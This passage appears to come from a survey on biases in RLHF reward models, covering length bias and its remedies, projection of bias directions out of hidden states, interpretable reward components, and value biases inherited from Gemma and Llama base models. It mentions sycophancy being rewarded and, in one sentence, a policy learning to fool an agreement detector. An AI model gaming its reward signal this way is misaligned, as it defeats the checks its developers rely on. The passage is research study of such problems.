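Balancing the data is the simplest remedy for length bias. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, this removed the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting policy gave much shorter answers and beat the ordinary PPO policy in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, balancing also removed the correlation, but the reward model's held-out accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward during PPO made training fail on two of the three datasets.

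*ODIN* (2024) keeps all the data and trains a reward model with two output layers on a shared network. Training makes one layer's score track response length and makes the other's independent of it. Developers discard the length layer before reinforcement learning. This almost eliminated the reward's correlation with length and produced a better policy.

Matched pairs can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon, padding or another unwanted feature to rejected responses and trained the reward models to keep scoring them below the chosen ones. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in their RewardBench scores. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models had favored these two features no more than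 people did, so the training made them favor the features less than people did.

Some current reward models have overcorrected for length too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, on math answers that were correct and short, correct and wordy, or wrong. An older model gave wordy answers higher scores. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to prevent this, penalized wordiness so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt, and adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. In 2022, Ouyang's team had suspected the opposite bias, that hedging was rewarded.

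Fein and colleagues correct such biases without retraining. They work on the hidden state from which the reward model computes its score. The team averages the hidden states of wordy answers, subtracts the average for short ones, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents wordiness. They then remove that direction from every hidden state h:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

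Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, with p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Then p · h = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so h_new = h − 2p = (0.8, −0.6). This has no component along p, so the score can no longer depend on that direction. Removing directions this way reduced the biases about length, doubt and answer order without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It didn't work well for sycophancy or for a bias toward the writing style of particular language models, which don't correspond to a single direction.

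*BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the output layer and selects which features to correct for each new dataset. It improved results on three bias benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, averaged over five reward models. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps a policy from becoming more sycophantic than its starting model. In their simplest case, the penalty equals the gap Δ. They didn't test this penalty, and it requires a program that reliably detects agreement. The policy could learn to fool that program.

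Another option is to build the reward from parts that people can inspect. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses, and how closely it relates to the prompt. On Anthropic's comparisons, this improved how well the scores separate chosen from rejected responses, from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The labels may themselves be biased, so better agreement with them doesn't mean less bias. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead splits the model's hidden state into many features and has GPT-4o describe each one from the texts that activate it. The descriptions are readable, but they are GPT-4o's interpretations of the features.

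### Values from the base model

Some biases come from the language model that a reward model is built from, rather than from the comparisons or the raters, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same comparisons. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

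The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based reward models favored words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based ones favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the original language models, before any preference training.

To see whether more comparisons would remove the gap between Gemma and Llama reward models, Christian and colleagues trained small versions of both with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during training, but with about 77,000 comparisons it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Largely closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even that many didn't close the gap between either model and one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000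 comparisons, though their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

Single words are a narrow test, and a reward model that favors "Freedom" as an answer may not score full responses very differently. Earlier work found similar patterns in answers of several tokens. To check for inherited values, developers can train reward models from different base models on the same comparisons and see where their scores disagree.
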